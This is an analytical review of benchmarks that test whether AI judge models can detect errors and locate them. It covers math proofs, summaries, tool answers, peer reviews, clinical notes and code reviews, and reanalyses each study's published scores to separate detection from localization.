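Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, brought a large improvement in locating errors. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini identified the first wrong step in 89% of the flawed grade-school solutions and 75% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 70% and 45% for GPT-4o. o1-mini also accepted more of the error-free solutions (98% and 92%, against 91% and 66%), so it did not do better simply by flagging more solutions. But missing an error and naming the wrong step count as the same failure in these scores, so they cannot be used to tell whether the gap between detecting and locating errors narrowed.

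*Hard2Verify* can. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which have no short final answer to check. The judge labels every step, and both its verdict and its first wrong step follow from those labels. The published scores are averages over flawed and error-free solutions. Because a judge's accuracy on error-free solutions is the same for both tasks, it is possible to work backwards from those averages to separate rates:

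| | Error-free solutions passed | Flawed solutions flagged | First wrong step named | Gap | Named, if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 20% | 6% | 14 points | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% | 35 points | 41% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 70% | 37% | 34 points | 52% |
| o3 | 90% | 76% | 46% | 30 points | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% | 39 points | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% | 26 points | 72% |

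GPT-4.1 has the smallest gap between detection and localization, but only because it detects so few errors. The gap is larger for judges that detect most errors but can't yet locate them, and smaller again for GPT-5. The trend is clearer in the share of detected errors that each judge locates correctly, which rises from 31% for GPT-4.1 to 72% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still blamed the wrong step in more than a quarter of the solutions it correctly rejected. False alarms are a less likely explanation for this than in *C2-Faith*, since GPT-5 flagged only 14% of the error-free solutions, although there were only about 42 of those.

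The results also depend on what the researchers ask for. When they asked directly for the first wrong step instead of for a label on every step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy at this task fell from 66% to 52%, and GPT-5's fell from 77% to 71%.

Weaker judges do especially badly on difficult problems. When asked to name the first wrong step, Llama 3.3 70B has an F1 of 58% on ProcessBench but only 2.5% on *Hard2Verify*, where it accepts almost everything. Performance also depends on which model wrote the solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in those of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker solver. Judges may therefore improve without locating a larger share of errors in practice if the models they supervise improve too.

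#### Results from 2026

Newer models have made further progress in locating injected errors. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) inserted an error into chains of logical deductions and used a symbolic prover to recompute every later step from the false result. The later steps are therefore consistent with the error, whereas in *C2-Faith* they still come from the original solution. On 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps, Gemini 3.1 located the first error in 82.5%, GPT-5 in 57.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 33.3% and GPT-4o in 16.0%.

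The same models labelled a larger share of individual steps correctly (94% for Gemini 3.1 and 87% for GPT-5). To locate the first error, a judge has to be right about every step up to and including it, so this gap doesn't establish Chi and Wang's conclusion that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification. If the first error is in step 5 and mistakes are independent, a judge that is right about 87% of steps will locate it 0.87⁵ = 50% of the time, and one that is right about 94% will locate it 73% of the time. Both models located the first error more often than these figures.

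Judging whole proofs remains difficult. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, accepted 112 invalid proofs. It also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that both models accepted had reasoning or structural errors. A judge that checks every step carefully could still miss such errors, because they may be visible only in the argument as a whole.

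Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 whole chains from ProcessBench's grade-school problems and from a medical test set with injected errors. It located the first error in 81% of the flawed mathematical chains but only 45% of the flawed medical ones, and it accepted 79% of the correct mathematical chains but 33% of the correct medical ones. None of these 2026 studies reports how often a judge rightly rejected a chain but blamed the wrong step, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between detecting and locating errors has narrowed since GPT-5.

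## False and unsupported statements in documents

A judge can often check a mathematical solution using only the problem and the solution itself. To check a summary or a biography, it has to compare the text with a source document or with what it knows about the world. These two standards sometimes give different results. Suppose an article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and a summary calls the asteroid Ryugu. The name is correct, but the article doesn't mention it. A judge should mark "Ryugu" as an error if it is checking the summary against the article, but not if it is checking whether the summary is true.

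The example comes from *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B could find everything in a summary that its source did not support. Of the errors the models missed, the most common kind was a true addition like "Ryugu". Annotators then replaced the true additions with false ones, for example by swapping London for another British city, and the judge caught 88.1% of the false ones. It might have caught some on a second try anyway, but such a high rate suggests that it had been relying on its own knowledge instead of the source.

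Researchers call unsupported statements hallucinations. For RAGTruth, a 2024 dataset that many later studies use, annotators compared each AI-written answer with the evidence the model had received and highlighted any words that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. If a restaurant's record leaves its ambience blank and the answer calls the place "casual", that word is unsupported. Some texts come without a source, so researchers have to find one. To build the HalluEntity dataset, researchers split AI-written biographies into single facts, checked them against Wikipedia and traced the false ones to particular names in the text.

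### Sentence scores and span scores

Huang and Lane combined RAGTruth, HalluEntity and four other datasets into SHAM-Bench. It has 6,461 examples, covering summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of structured data, and answers to questions with and without a source. GPT-5 retrieved sources for the examples that had none.

GPT-5-mini, prompted to compare each text with the evidence and copy out the unsupported words, had an average F1 of 0.69 by sentence and 0.50 by span. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth did slightly better on spans, at 0.52, but only because it did very well on data similar to its training data. It scored 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.32 on summaries from another dataset, FaithBench. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain errors, marked too much text. Its span F1 was 0.07 on RAGTruth's questions, where errors are rare.

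The difference between GPT-5-mini's two scores, 19 points, looks like a detection-localization gap. But a sentence label is already a location, so both scores measure localization, one more coarsely than the other. The difference also varies a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Words marked as wrong | Sentence F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 3% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth, structured data | 4% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
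| RAGTruth, questions | 4% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Zhou and colleagues, translations | 14% | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| FAVABench | 14% | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| FaithBench | 15% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| HalluEntity | 23% | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Mu-SHROOM | 33% | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Zhou and colleagues, summaries | 47% | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Much of this pattern comes from averaging F1 over texts. An error-free text gets the same score, either 1 or 0, on both measures, so including such texts makes the two averages closer, regardless of how well the judge locates errors.

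Sentence F1 can also be high for a judge with no skill. In the last row, 91% of the summaries contain an error, and the summaries average about 20 words, so most are probably a single sentence. A judge that flagged every sentence would score about 0.91, higher than GPT-5-mini. The detector trained on PsiloQA, which marked nearly everything, scored higher than GPT-5-mini on these summaries both by sentence (0.91) and by span (0.55).

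Span F1 may understate how often GPT-5-mini found the right place. The model's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 annotated spans (75%), but their boundaries were often far from the annotated ones. When it marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words too long, and when it marked too little, they were 31 words too short.

Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans GPT-5-mini had missed entirely. It attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes, such as marking a fair paraphrase as an error. Excluding those spans, GPT-5-mini would have found 89%. That figure is probably too high, because nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, and some of the spans GPT-5-mini did find may also be annotation mistakes.

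### Verdicts and spans on the same answers

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) scores whole answers and spans on the same test set. The answers come from AI assistants that have used a tool, such as a weather service, and have to report what it returned. Of the 11,606 answers, 5,252 are clean. The others contradict the tool's output, add something it doesn't support, offer an action that no available tool can perform, or leave out something the user needed. The researchers created many of the contradictions by changing the tool's output instead of the answer, so those answers contain no trace of an edit.

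The table gives average F1 scores for the three kinds of error that have a span (omissions don't). The last two columns are estimates.

| | Answer F1 | Span F1 | Flawed answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 66 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61 | 66 | 89% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 62 | 68 | 96% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 68 | 44 | 74% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 95 | 79 | 98% | 3% |

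Ivanov and colleagues score spans only on flawed answers where the model has already identified the type of error, so the span F1 leaves out every flawed answer that the model passed or misclassified. The first three models may therefore only appear to be better at locating errors than at detecting them.

Unlike the span scores, the answer scores count false alarms on clean answers. The score for each type of error seems to cover the answers with that error and all 5,252 clean answers. A judge that flagged everything would then have an F1 of 31 for contradictions, 47 for unsupported additions and 37 for impossible offers, which are exactly the scores of one detector trained on PsiloQA. If the scores were calculated this way, the estimates in the table can be derived from them. By these estimates, the general models caught about nine in ten flawed answers, but their answer scores were low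 because they also flagged a third of the clean ones.

The model trained on ToolHACE rarely raises false alarms, but its span F1 is still 16 points below its answer F1. The matching rule may explain some of this gap. A judge's span counts only if the words it shares with the annotated span make up at least three-quarters of the words that appear in either span. If the error is ten words long and the judge marks those ten plus four more, the overlap is 10/14, or 71%, and the judge gets no credit. Errors that fill a whole sentence are easier to match. GPT-4o had a span F1 of 78 for impossible offers, which are often complete sentences, and 51 for contradictions, which may be a single number.

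Training on RAGTruth seems to have taught Qwen3.5-2B to notice contradictions, but not to mark them the way ToolHACE does. Its F1 for contradictions was 71 when scored by answer and 22 when scored by span.

#### Errors in peer reviews

A peer review of a scientific paper is harder to check than a weather report because the paper is long and technical, and the review mixes factual claims ("the authors omit a baseline") with opinions that the paper can't confirm or refute. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert false claims into human-written reviews of machine learning papers. Judges then had to say whether a review contained a false claim and mark the words that made it.

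GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 73% of the originals. Its F1 for verdicts was 0.68, only slightly above the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every review. Few of the flagged originals can have contained real mistakes by the reviewers, since a manual check of 1,161 other reviews found only 20.

Its span scores were better, with an F1 of 0.46 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.58 when any overlap counted. Qwen3-32B scored 0.30 and 0.50. Judges that found roughly the right words often missed the exact boundaries, but training on marked reviews raised Qwen3-32B's scores to 0.86 and 0.90.

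Those high scores are for inserted errors. On the 1,161 natural reviews, a trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 real errors but had a false alarm rate of 22%, or about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

### Matching descriptions instead of spans

Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by having judges describe each error in a sentence. In one of their examples, the source says the police investigated Philips and let it continue operating, but the summary says Amazon was "ordered by the police to cease operations". Highlighting those words does not show whether the mistake is the order, the police or the company. A judge describing the error can write that the summary reports a shutdown when the source reports permission to continue.

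The FINAL benchmark has 1,405 summaries, 284 of them error-free. Its creators started from an existing dataset, rewrote its explanations so that each covered a single error, and used a language model to suggest errors that the original annotators had missed. After people reviewed the suggestions, the number of errors was 31% higher. Of the 500 summaries labeled consistent in the original dataset, 128 contained an error, so a judge tested on the original labels would have been marked wrong for finding those errors.

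GPT-4o scores each judge by matching the judge's descriptions of errors with the annotators'. Compared with matches made by people, GPT-4o's had 95% precision and 92% recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models from 2024, with an F1 of 0.67. This F1 isn't directly comparable with a span score, because a judge that marks the right words for the wrong reason can score well on spans but not on descriptions.

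FINAL also tested Claude with perfect detection by telling it which summaries contained errors and having it list errors only for those. Claude's precision rose from 66% to 75% and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.71, but it still found only 67% of the errors.

The models did worse when they had to reach the verdict themselves before listing any errors. Claude's recall fell to 51%, because it passed many flawed summaries and never looked for their errors. The researchers also compared direct verdicts with verdicts inferred from a list of errors, where a summary counted as inconsistent if the model listed even one error. The inferred verdicts had a higher F1, while the direct verdicts had fewer false alarms but more misses. Asking for locations may therefore improve detection, perhaps because the model has to go through the summary more thoroughly. The size of the gap between a judge's detection and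 localization can also depend on whether researchers ask for the verdict separately.

### Errors that only local readers notice

Some errors don't contradict a source or any fact a judge could look up. One AI-written story uses the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate that scent with funerals. *JuICE* (2026) collects 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors from 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two local people and two AI judges marked each response independently. The researchers kept an error only if every person who reviewed it agreed.

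Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest span F1, 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50, Gemini 3 Flash at 0.46 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.44. Spans had to overlap by only 20% to match, a much looser rule than ToolHACE's. In a separate test, the judges saw one sentence at a time, with the full response for context, and said whether it contained an error. This removed the need to find error boundaries, but scores barely improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.57, GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 0.37 because it flagged only 24% of the flawed sentences. The main difficulty seems to be recognizing that something is wrong, and a judge that can't do that will fail at both detection and localization.

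The six best judges found 36% to 72% of plain mistakes in language, but only 19% to 31% of places where essential cultural context was missing. These figures may overstate the judges' ability, since earlier Gemini and GPT models helped find the errors originally. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked.

### Longer documents

A research paper gives a judge far more places to look than a summary does. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed a paper's main claims, then edited one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model then tried to find each error, and the researchers discarded those it found or considered too easy. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. The benchmark has 713 flawed papers, each with one inserted error.

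The judge reads the whole paper as a PDF and returns up to ten passages, starting with the most serious. No passage may be longer than the longest one in the answer key, which prevents the judge from highlighting entire pages. The judge succeeds if any of its passages matches any part of the text affected by the error, either by word overlap or in the opinion of an AI grader. This scoring matched human judgments in 246 of 253 cases.

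| | First guess | First three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The last column partly reflects how many guesses each model made. GPT-5 returned between eight and nine passages on average, and Gemini returned fewer than four. With three guesses each, their scores differed by less than four points.

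*FLAWS* can't show whether the models would have detected the errors, because every paper was flawed and the models were told to look for errors. It also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it has no shorter versions of the same papers, and Xi and colleagues also lowered the scores by removing the errors that a strong model could find.

A rough calculation suggests that length alone might make an error harder to locate. Suppose a judge always flags the one real error but also flags 2% of sound sentences. It will raise 0.4 false flags on average in a 20-sentence answer and 8 in a 400-sentence paper. If the false flags are independent and the judge lists all its flags in random order, its first guess will be right about 82% of the time for the answer and 12% for the paper. Its first ten guesses will still include the real error in about 95% of papers.

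GPT-5's first guess was about as accurate as this imaginary judge's, but its ten guesses together were much less accurate, so competition from false suspicions can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 often stopped before its tenth guess, so in many papers it probably never identified the inserted error as a possibility. When it did list the error, the error came first 23% of the time. That is better than the roughly 12% expected from a random order, although a random order has more chances to succeed when an error affects several passages.

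Length can make detection harder too. In HalluPeer, GPT-5.2 judged both single sentences and whole reviews. Based on its scores, it wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound sentences. If it applied the same standard to a review with ten sound sentences, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag that review 83% of the time. Its actual false alarm rate for whole reviews was about 73%. A longer document can therefore lower both detection and location scores, so the gap between them could grow or shrink.

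SHAM-Bench has a similar contrast between Mu-SHROOM and FAVABench, which both contain answers to open questions. The answers average 46 words in Mu-SHROOM and 278 in FAVABench. GPT-5-mini's sentence F1 was 0.94 on the shorter answers and 0.45 on the longer ones, and its span F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.26. The shorter answers also contain a larger share of wrong words and were annotated by different people, so length alone may not explain the gap.

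Natural errors in long texts may be harder still to locate. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on image descriptions averaging more than 200 words. Some contained errors that Gemini 3 Pro had made while describing the image, and others contained injected errors. The researchers removed injected errors that GPT-5.2 could spot without seeing the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.66 for marking the remaining injected errors and 0.12 for the natural ones. Its recall also fell from 66% to 12%, so it missed most of the natural errors as well as raising false alarms. Rarer errors would lower precision, but they would not explain the drop in recall.

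## Finding the right place but giving the wrong verdict

Locating an error in a ten-sentence clinical note can be easier than detecting it, because the judge has few sentences to choose from. A judge gets credit for a location only after flagging the note, so it can't locate more errors than it flags. It can still be better at locating errors than detecting them if it names the right sentence in most of the flawed notes it flags, but also flags so many clean notes that its verdicts are little better than guesses.

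### Pairs of notes that differ in one sentence

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of notes built mainly from medical exam questions. Each pair describes the same case, once with the right answer to the question and once with a wrong one. Language models helped write the notes, and two clinicians reviewed each note. Medical annotators did something similar for *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024). In one of the flawed *MEDEC* notes, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game and is diagnosed with aortic stenosis. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

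*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, by Zhang and Beheshti, uses 680 such pairs in four test sets: two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) created the Japanese notes for *MedRECT*. Fifteen open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, judged each note without seeing its partner. Each model ran with two prompts and two sampling settings, and the main results are averages over the four combinations.

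The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge flags the flawed note and passes the clean one. Random guessing would score 25%. A judge that flagged everything would score 0%, even though its F1 would be 0.67. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged below 25%. On the MEDEC pairs, the three models with the highest F1 got the fewest pairs right, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

The table shows six of the models. The last column is an estimate of how often each model got both notes wrong, passing the flawed one and flagging the clean one.

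| | Flawed notes flagged | Clean notes flagged | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 49% | 28% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 27% | 26% | 5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 44% | 23% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64% | 49% | 20% | 5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85% | 79% | 10% | 4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 93% | 5% | 3% |

A model that scores below 25% may still tell flawed notes from clean ones at least as well as a coin flip. Coin flips give the two notes unrelated verdicts, while a model usually gives two nearly identical notes the same verdict. When the verdicts differed, Qwen 3-32B was right about 80% of the time and Gemma 3-4B about 59%. Some of these models might do much better if they could compare the two versions, but someone checking a real note doesn't have a corrected copy.

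How often the models flagged notes also varied with the language and the prompt. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. One prompt told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. With that prompt and no random sampling, Llama 3.1-70B flagged 19% of the MEDEC notes, compared with 70% under the neutral prompt. Its balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 57% and 59%.

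Zhang and Beheshti found that GPT-5 mini judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about nine times in ten. They tested only GPT-5 mini's verdicts, so their results don't show whether it also locates errors better.

### What the models quoted

Each response had to quote the wrong text exactly, then give a short analysis, a confidence rating and the verdict. The most common failure was flagging both notes. For those pairs, the researchers checked whether the quotation matched the sentence that differed between the notes. A quotation counted as a match if one text contained the other or at least 60% of the words matched.

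| | Quoted in the flawed note | Quoted in the clean note | Quoted in both | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC, English | 69% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| MedErrBench, English | 87% | 82% | 75% | 9% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 70% | 64% | 60% | 28% |
| MedRECT, Japanese | 42% | 26% | 18% | 10% |

The first two columns average the 15 models' rates, and the third pools all their responses. The figures leave out pairs where the model passed either note, so none of them covers all flawed notes.

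When a model quotes the key sentence in both notes, it has found the right place but can't tell which version is wrong. In the baseball example, it would object to both aortic stenosis and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. On MEDEC, 39% of these failures followed this pattern. In another 30%, the model quoted the error in the flawed note but something else in the clean one. Those failures are weaker evidence that the model can't judge the key sentence, since it may have accepted the correct diagnosis and wrongly objected to something else.

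The models may also quote the key sentence because it is prominent, as it usually states a diagnosis or a treatment, where most readers would expect a medical error. The clean notes help test this because they contain a correct version of the sentence. On the English MedErrBench pairs, the models quoted it almost as often in the clean note (82%) as in the flawed one (87%), so most of their apparent skill at locating errors there probably comes from the sentence's prominence. On MEDEC the difference was 26 points, which suggests that the error itself also affected which sentence they quoted. This comparison slightly understates the models' skill, since it excludes every pair where a model accepted the correct sentence and passed the clean note.

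The researchers asked the model to quote text that was wrong, so a quotation was at least nominally a claim of error. But the format may have encouraged that claim. The model had to give the quotation first, or answer "no" if it couldn't provide one. A model that began by quoting a suspicious sentence had nearly committed itself to flagging the note before it wrote any analysis. The researchers also didn't score the analysis, so a model could get credit for quoting the aortic stenosis sentence even if it objected to something in it other than the actual error.

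### Flagging a note and naming the sentence

MEDEC's full test set has 925 notes, of which 475 contain one error. The judge either passes the note or gives the number of the wrong sentence and a correction. Ben Abacha and colleagues report accuracy for verdicts and for sentences, but the sentence score also gives credit for passing a clean note. Their results for each type of error make it possible to separate the two:

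| | Flawed notes flagged | Right sentence, if flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 86% | 22% |

The two models differed greatly in how readily they flagged notes, but when they flagged a flawed note, they were almost equally good at naming the sentence with the error. o1-preview flagged nearly all the flawed notes, so its success at naming the sentence wasn't a result of flagging only the obvious errors. It named the right sentence in 83% of all flawed notes, but its balanced accuracy for verdicts was only 67%.

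Two doctors also judged some of the notes. The first gave the right verdict on 79.6% of theirs, compared with 70.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full set. On the sentence score, the first doctor and Claude were almost equal (65.9% against 65.6%). The second doctor was only slightly ahead of Claude on both measures.

GPT-5, a newer model, shows the same pattern more strongly. Iwase and colleagues tested it on 458 notes from MEDEC that had passed an automated quality check. It correctly identified the erroneous sentence in 96.3% of the flawed notes. Its verdicts had an F1 of 0.818, while flagging every note would have scored 0.693. These scores imply that it flagged between 44% and 50% of the notes labeled clean. Some of those notes may contain real errors, because clinicians did not systematically review them.

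GPT-5 raised one of its false alarms on a note about a woman with muscle weakness and a rash. According to the note, she was diagnosed with dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease, after blood was drawn and two routine tests came back normal. GPT-5 rewrote the sentence to say the tests showed raised muscle enzymes. That result would support the diagnosis, but leaving it out doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

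Training can also make a judge better at locating errors without making it better at detecting them. After fine-tuning on flawed and clean notes, Qwen3-32B named the right sentence in 90.9% of the flawed English notes, up from 83.5%. Its F1 for verdicts went from 0.740 to 0.728, a difference small enough to be chance.

#### Models that named the wrong sentence

In Ma and colleagues' results, this pattern depends on the model. Their English test set has 208 notes, half of which contain errors. The counts below assume that the sentence score covers all 208 notes and gives credit for correctly identifying error-free notes, as in MEDEC.

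| | Right verdict | Right verdict but wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 162 notes | 1 note |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 121 notes | 1 note |
| GPT-4o | 124 notes | 52 notes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 107 notes | 72 notes |

DeepSeek-R1 did not get many more verdicts right than the 104 expected from guessing, but when it correctly flagged a note as flawed, it almost never named the wrong sentence. GPT-4o's verdicts were about as accurate, but it named the wrong sentence in at least half of the flawed notes it flagged.

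Ma and colleagues say sentence scores are lower because a verdict has two options while a location has many, but that can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 had so little trouble. GPT-4o's verdict and sentence scores were 25 points apart here but only 9 points apart on MEDEC's similar notes, so some of its mistakes may come from how it reported sentence numbers.

### Checking an answer against its sources

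A clinical judge has to know which diagnosis fits the symptoms, but the judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* can look up the correct fact in the original passages. The researchers started with questions and source passages, then had a model change one fact wherever it appeared in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged all the answers, including their own, against the original passages.

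The judges flagged 78% to 91% of the answers that repeated the false fact. For 94.0% to 98.5% of the answers they flagged, the passage they cited was one the researchers had altered. The judges in *C2-Faith* named the exact wrong step in only 63% to 72% of the altered chains they flagged.

Citing a passage is an easier task, however. The researchers had altered every passage that stated the fact (a median of two per question), so a judge could cite any of them. The judge also had to state the false claim from the answer, and its statement contained the false value in only 71% to 84% of cases. Many of the other statements were paraphrases, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the judge identified the wrong claim.

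The verdicts were also better than they first appeared. The judges flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error, and the automatic scoring counted these as false alarms. A reviewer checked 25 of them and found that 22 contained a different real error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear. This was a small audit by one person, but it suggests that these judges could both detect and locate errors when they had a source to compare with. The study shows reliable localization after detection, without the poor verdicts of the clinical studies.

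### Why these errors are easy to locate

All these tests use fairly short inputs. The English MedErrBench notes average about 11 sentences and the Chinese ones fewer than four, whereas a judge checking a research paper may have hundreds of sentences to choose from. Each flawed note also has just one error, and several prompts include this information, so the judge doesn't have to decide which of several errors to report.

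The errors in the paired notes are substitutions, which, unlike omissions, leave a wrong word or phrase to quote. Zhang and Beheshti say their method could also compare a complete note with one that omits a finding, but the public sets of paired notes they used have no omission errors.

Exam-based notes also follow a familiar pattern, with symptoms and test results leading to a diagnosis or treatment. MEDEC's hospital notes allow a partial check on how much this matters. Medical students altered real notes from three hospital systems, making sure each error contradicted at least two other parts of the note. Among the flawed notes it flagged, o1-preview named the wrong sentence in roughly 20% to 23% of the hospital notes and about 8% of the exam-based ones.

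The first doctor had even more trouble with the hospital notes, giving the right verdict on 76% but scoring only 42% when identifying the right sentence was also required. The same doctor scored 81% and 77% on the exam-based notes. The second doctor had no such difficulty, scoring 77% and 71% on the hospital notes. A reader who notices that two statements conflict may still pick the wrong one as the error. The judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* didn't have this problem because they could treat the source as correct and the answer as wrong.

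## Faults in code and in agent transcripts

Programmers can blame the wrong line of code, just as readers who spot a conflict in a clinical note can blame the wrong sentence. The line where a program crashes is often not the line that caused the crash. Suppose an online shop's checkout function gets a product's price from a separate price function and multiplies it by the quantity. A developer changes the price function so that it returns nothing for discontinued products. When a customer next tries to buy one, the checkout function crashes, although nobody has edited it.

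A judge reviewing this change could decide whether it is defective, name the faulty file or line, or write a comment that identifies the defect, such as "The price function can now return nothing, and checkout doesn't handle that." A judge that labeled every large change defective would sometimes be right. It could also name the right file by luck, because the developer edited only one file. A correct comment is much harder to write by luck, but it may describe the defect without pointing to a line.

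### Comments on proposed changes

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantial changes to 500 of them, an average of 1.9 each. They had asked for none in the other 500, and a search of later bug fixes found nothing they had missed.

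An AI review is free text, so a language model splits it into separate issues and then checks which of the human requests those issues cover. A request counts as found if at least one AI comment raises the same issue, and a comment that matches no request counts as a false alarm. Three people and several models did this matching for 100 reviews. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of raters.

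The table shows results for four models given the same review prompt. Functional problems are those that affect what the program does, rather than how tidy or well documented it is.

| | Precision | Recall | Recall, functional problems | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 36% | 65% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 44% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 23% | 41% | 1.3 |
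| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 20% | 38% | 1.3 |

GPT-5 found about two-thirds of the functional problems, but it also raised about two false alarms per pull request, which a developer would have had to read.

The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 670 comments on the 500 pull requests that needed changes and about 650 on the 500 that didn't. The number of comments was therefore almost useless for telling the two groups apart. On the pull requests that needed changes, about a third of its comments matched a human request, twice its overall precision. Like some of the clinical judges, it was more useful when someone already knew there was a problem.

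Zeng and colleagues read 100 of Gemini's false alarms about functional problems. Nearly half ignored surrounding code that made the flagged code safe. For example, one comment warned that a variable might have the wrong type, although the same change had created it with the right type. Another 16% were too vague to act on. None of the main categories of false alarm consisted of real problems that the human reviewers had missed, so an incomplete answer key probably doesn't explain most of the false alarms.

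#### Bugs that reviewers missed

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) builds its answer key from bugs instead of review comments. It takes known bug fixes from SWE-Bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, and traces the lines each fix changed back to the pull request that introduced them. The AI reviewer is given that earlier pull request. The test is hard partly because the original reviewers let these bugs through.

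The hand-checked part of the benchmark has 174 pull requests with one known bug each. The best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which could revise their own reviews, caught about 33% of the bugs. They caught 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, respectively, but only about 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, caught 8% of the bugs even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, so a reviewer can evidently make sensible suggestions about a change and still miss the bug.

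Every pull request in this test contains a bug, so the test doesn't measure the false alarm rate on clean changes. The scoring is also rather uncertain, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of three AI judges that decided whether comments identified the bug, agreed with the majority of three developers on 72% of 60 comments. The tracing could also identify the wrong change. If the shop's developers fixed the crash by adding a check to the checkout function, tracing the edited lines would lead to the change that added the function years ago, not the one that broke it.

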